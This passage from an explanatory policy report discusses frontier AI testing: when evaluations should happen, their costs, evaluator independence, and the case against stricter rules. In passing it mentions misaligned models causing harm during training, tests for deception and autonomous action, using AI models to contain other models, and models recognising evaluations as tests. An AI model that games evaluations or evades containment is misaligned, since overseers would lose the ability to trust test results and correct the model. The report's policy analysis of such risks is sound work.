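These costs rise in steps, because a model that may have Critical hacking ability needs stricter security than its predecessors. OpenAI expects AI models to take over most security work soon, which could limit the growth in staff time. The developer would then also have to test whether it can trust those models to contain other models.

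### When to test and who should pay

Many rules treat release as the main deadline for testing, but that deadline matters less if a model can do harm earlier. Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued after one of the incidents that a capable misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. He and some other evaluators want outside testing to start during training. OpenAI has moved in this direction for its own work. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

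When to test a model depends on the risk. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, unskilled attackers usually become a serious concern only once a model is widely available, so tests for that kind of misuse can wait until close to release. Tests for deception, autonomous action, or abilities that a sophisticated thief might want need to happen earlier. Later tests are still necessary, because an unfinished model is a poor guide to the finished one.

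Testing at every stage does not have to multiply the total effort. If a full assessment takes 100 units of effort and a light check takes 10, one full assessment and five light checks take 150, while six full assessments take 600. The saving depends on the light checks detecting when a full assessment is needed, which saturated benchmarks cannot do.

Internal use gets less attention than release. Anthropic's 30-day limit for the analysis starts when the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, so its staff may already be using the model when the analysis appears. After release, continuous monitoring can reveal failures that testers missed, but it cannot prevent the first failure.

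Lawrence Chan told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with developers because access is voluntary, and a tester who also depends on the developer for income has another reason to be agreeable. Anthropic says that external reviewers of its Risk Reports should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue. However, its policy requires an external review in only two cases. The first is when a model crosses its threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for a review, which may then be private.

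OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that would run evaluations before deployment and support independent assessments. This would make testers less dependent on developers, though taxpayers would presumably pay for it. OpenAI has also published principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one is that developers should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for jailbreaks that others could copy, but without a deadline it would let a developer delay the publication of unfavorable findings.

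Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. A similar minimum for evaluation would need to grow over time. For illustration, suppose testing costs 1% as much as training this year, training costs triple each year, and the cost of the necessary tests grows 6.9-fold a year. Testing would then cost 2.3% as much as training next year and 5.3% the year after, so even a minimum set at a fixed share of training costs could become too small.

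### The case against requiring more

Opponents of stricter requirements can point to the harm caused by delay. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops to put protections in place while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a good argument against one company acting alone, but a much weaker one against a rule that applies to all companies. Williams and Freund reach the same conclusion and say Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation. A developer can also reduce the delay by applying strong safeguards early and testing further during a limited deployment.

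Small developers would find it harder to pay for tests and staff. Legislators can exempt them, as New York does by covering only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law for developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The company adds that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and a capability threshold may then make more sense. Small developers would have to do some testing to learn whether they met that threshold, though a quick comparison on benchmarks would probably be enough for most.

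Requirements can also lead to tests that provide little information. Anthropic's three-month interval encouraged rushed elicitation, and its quick biology tests stopped being useful as models improved. If a law fixed the number of trials, developers could meet it by repeating cheap tests that their models always pass or recognise as tests. A rule that requires more work above a capability threshold also gives developers a reason not to find that their models have crossed it. Williams and Freund describe this incentive in Anthropic's old policy, under which reaching a higher threshold could have required very costly protections or a pause.

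Regulators could instead require a convincing safety case and let someone other than the developer decide whether the evidence is good enough. Anthropic recommends such third-party judgement for the whole industry, but says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for comprehensive outside review of its Risk Reports. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.
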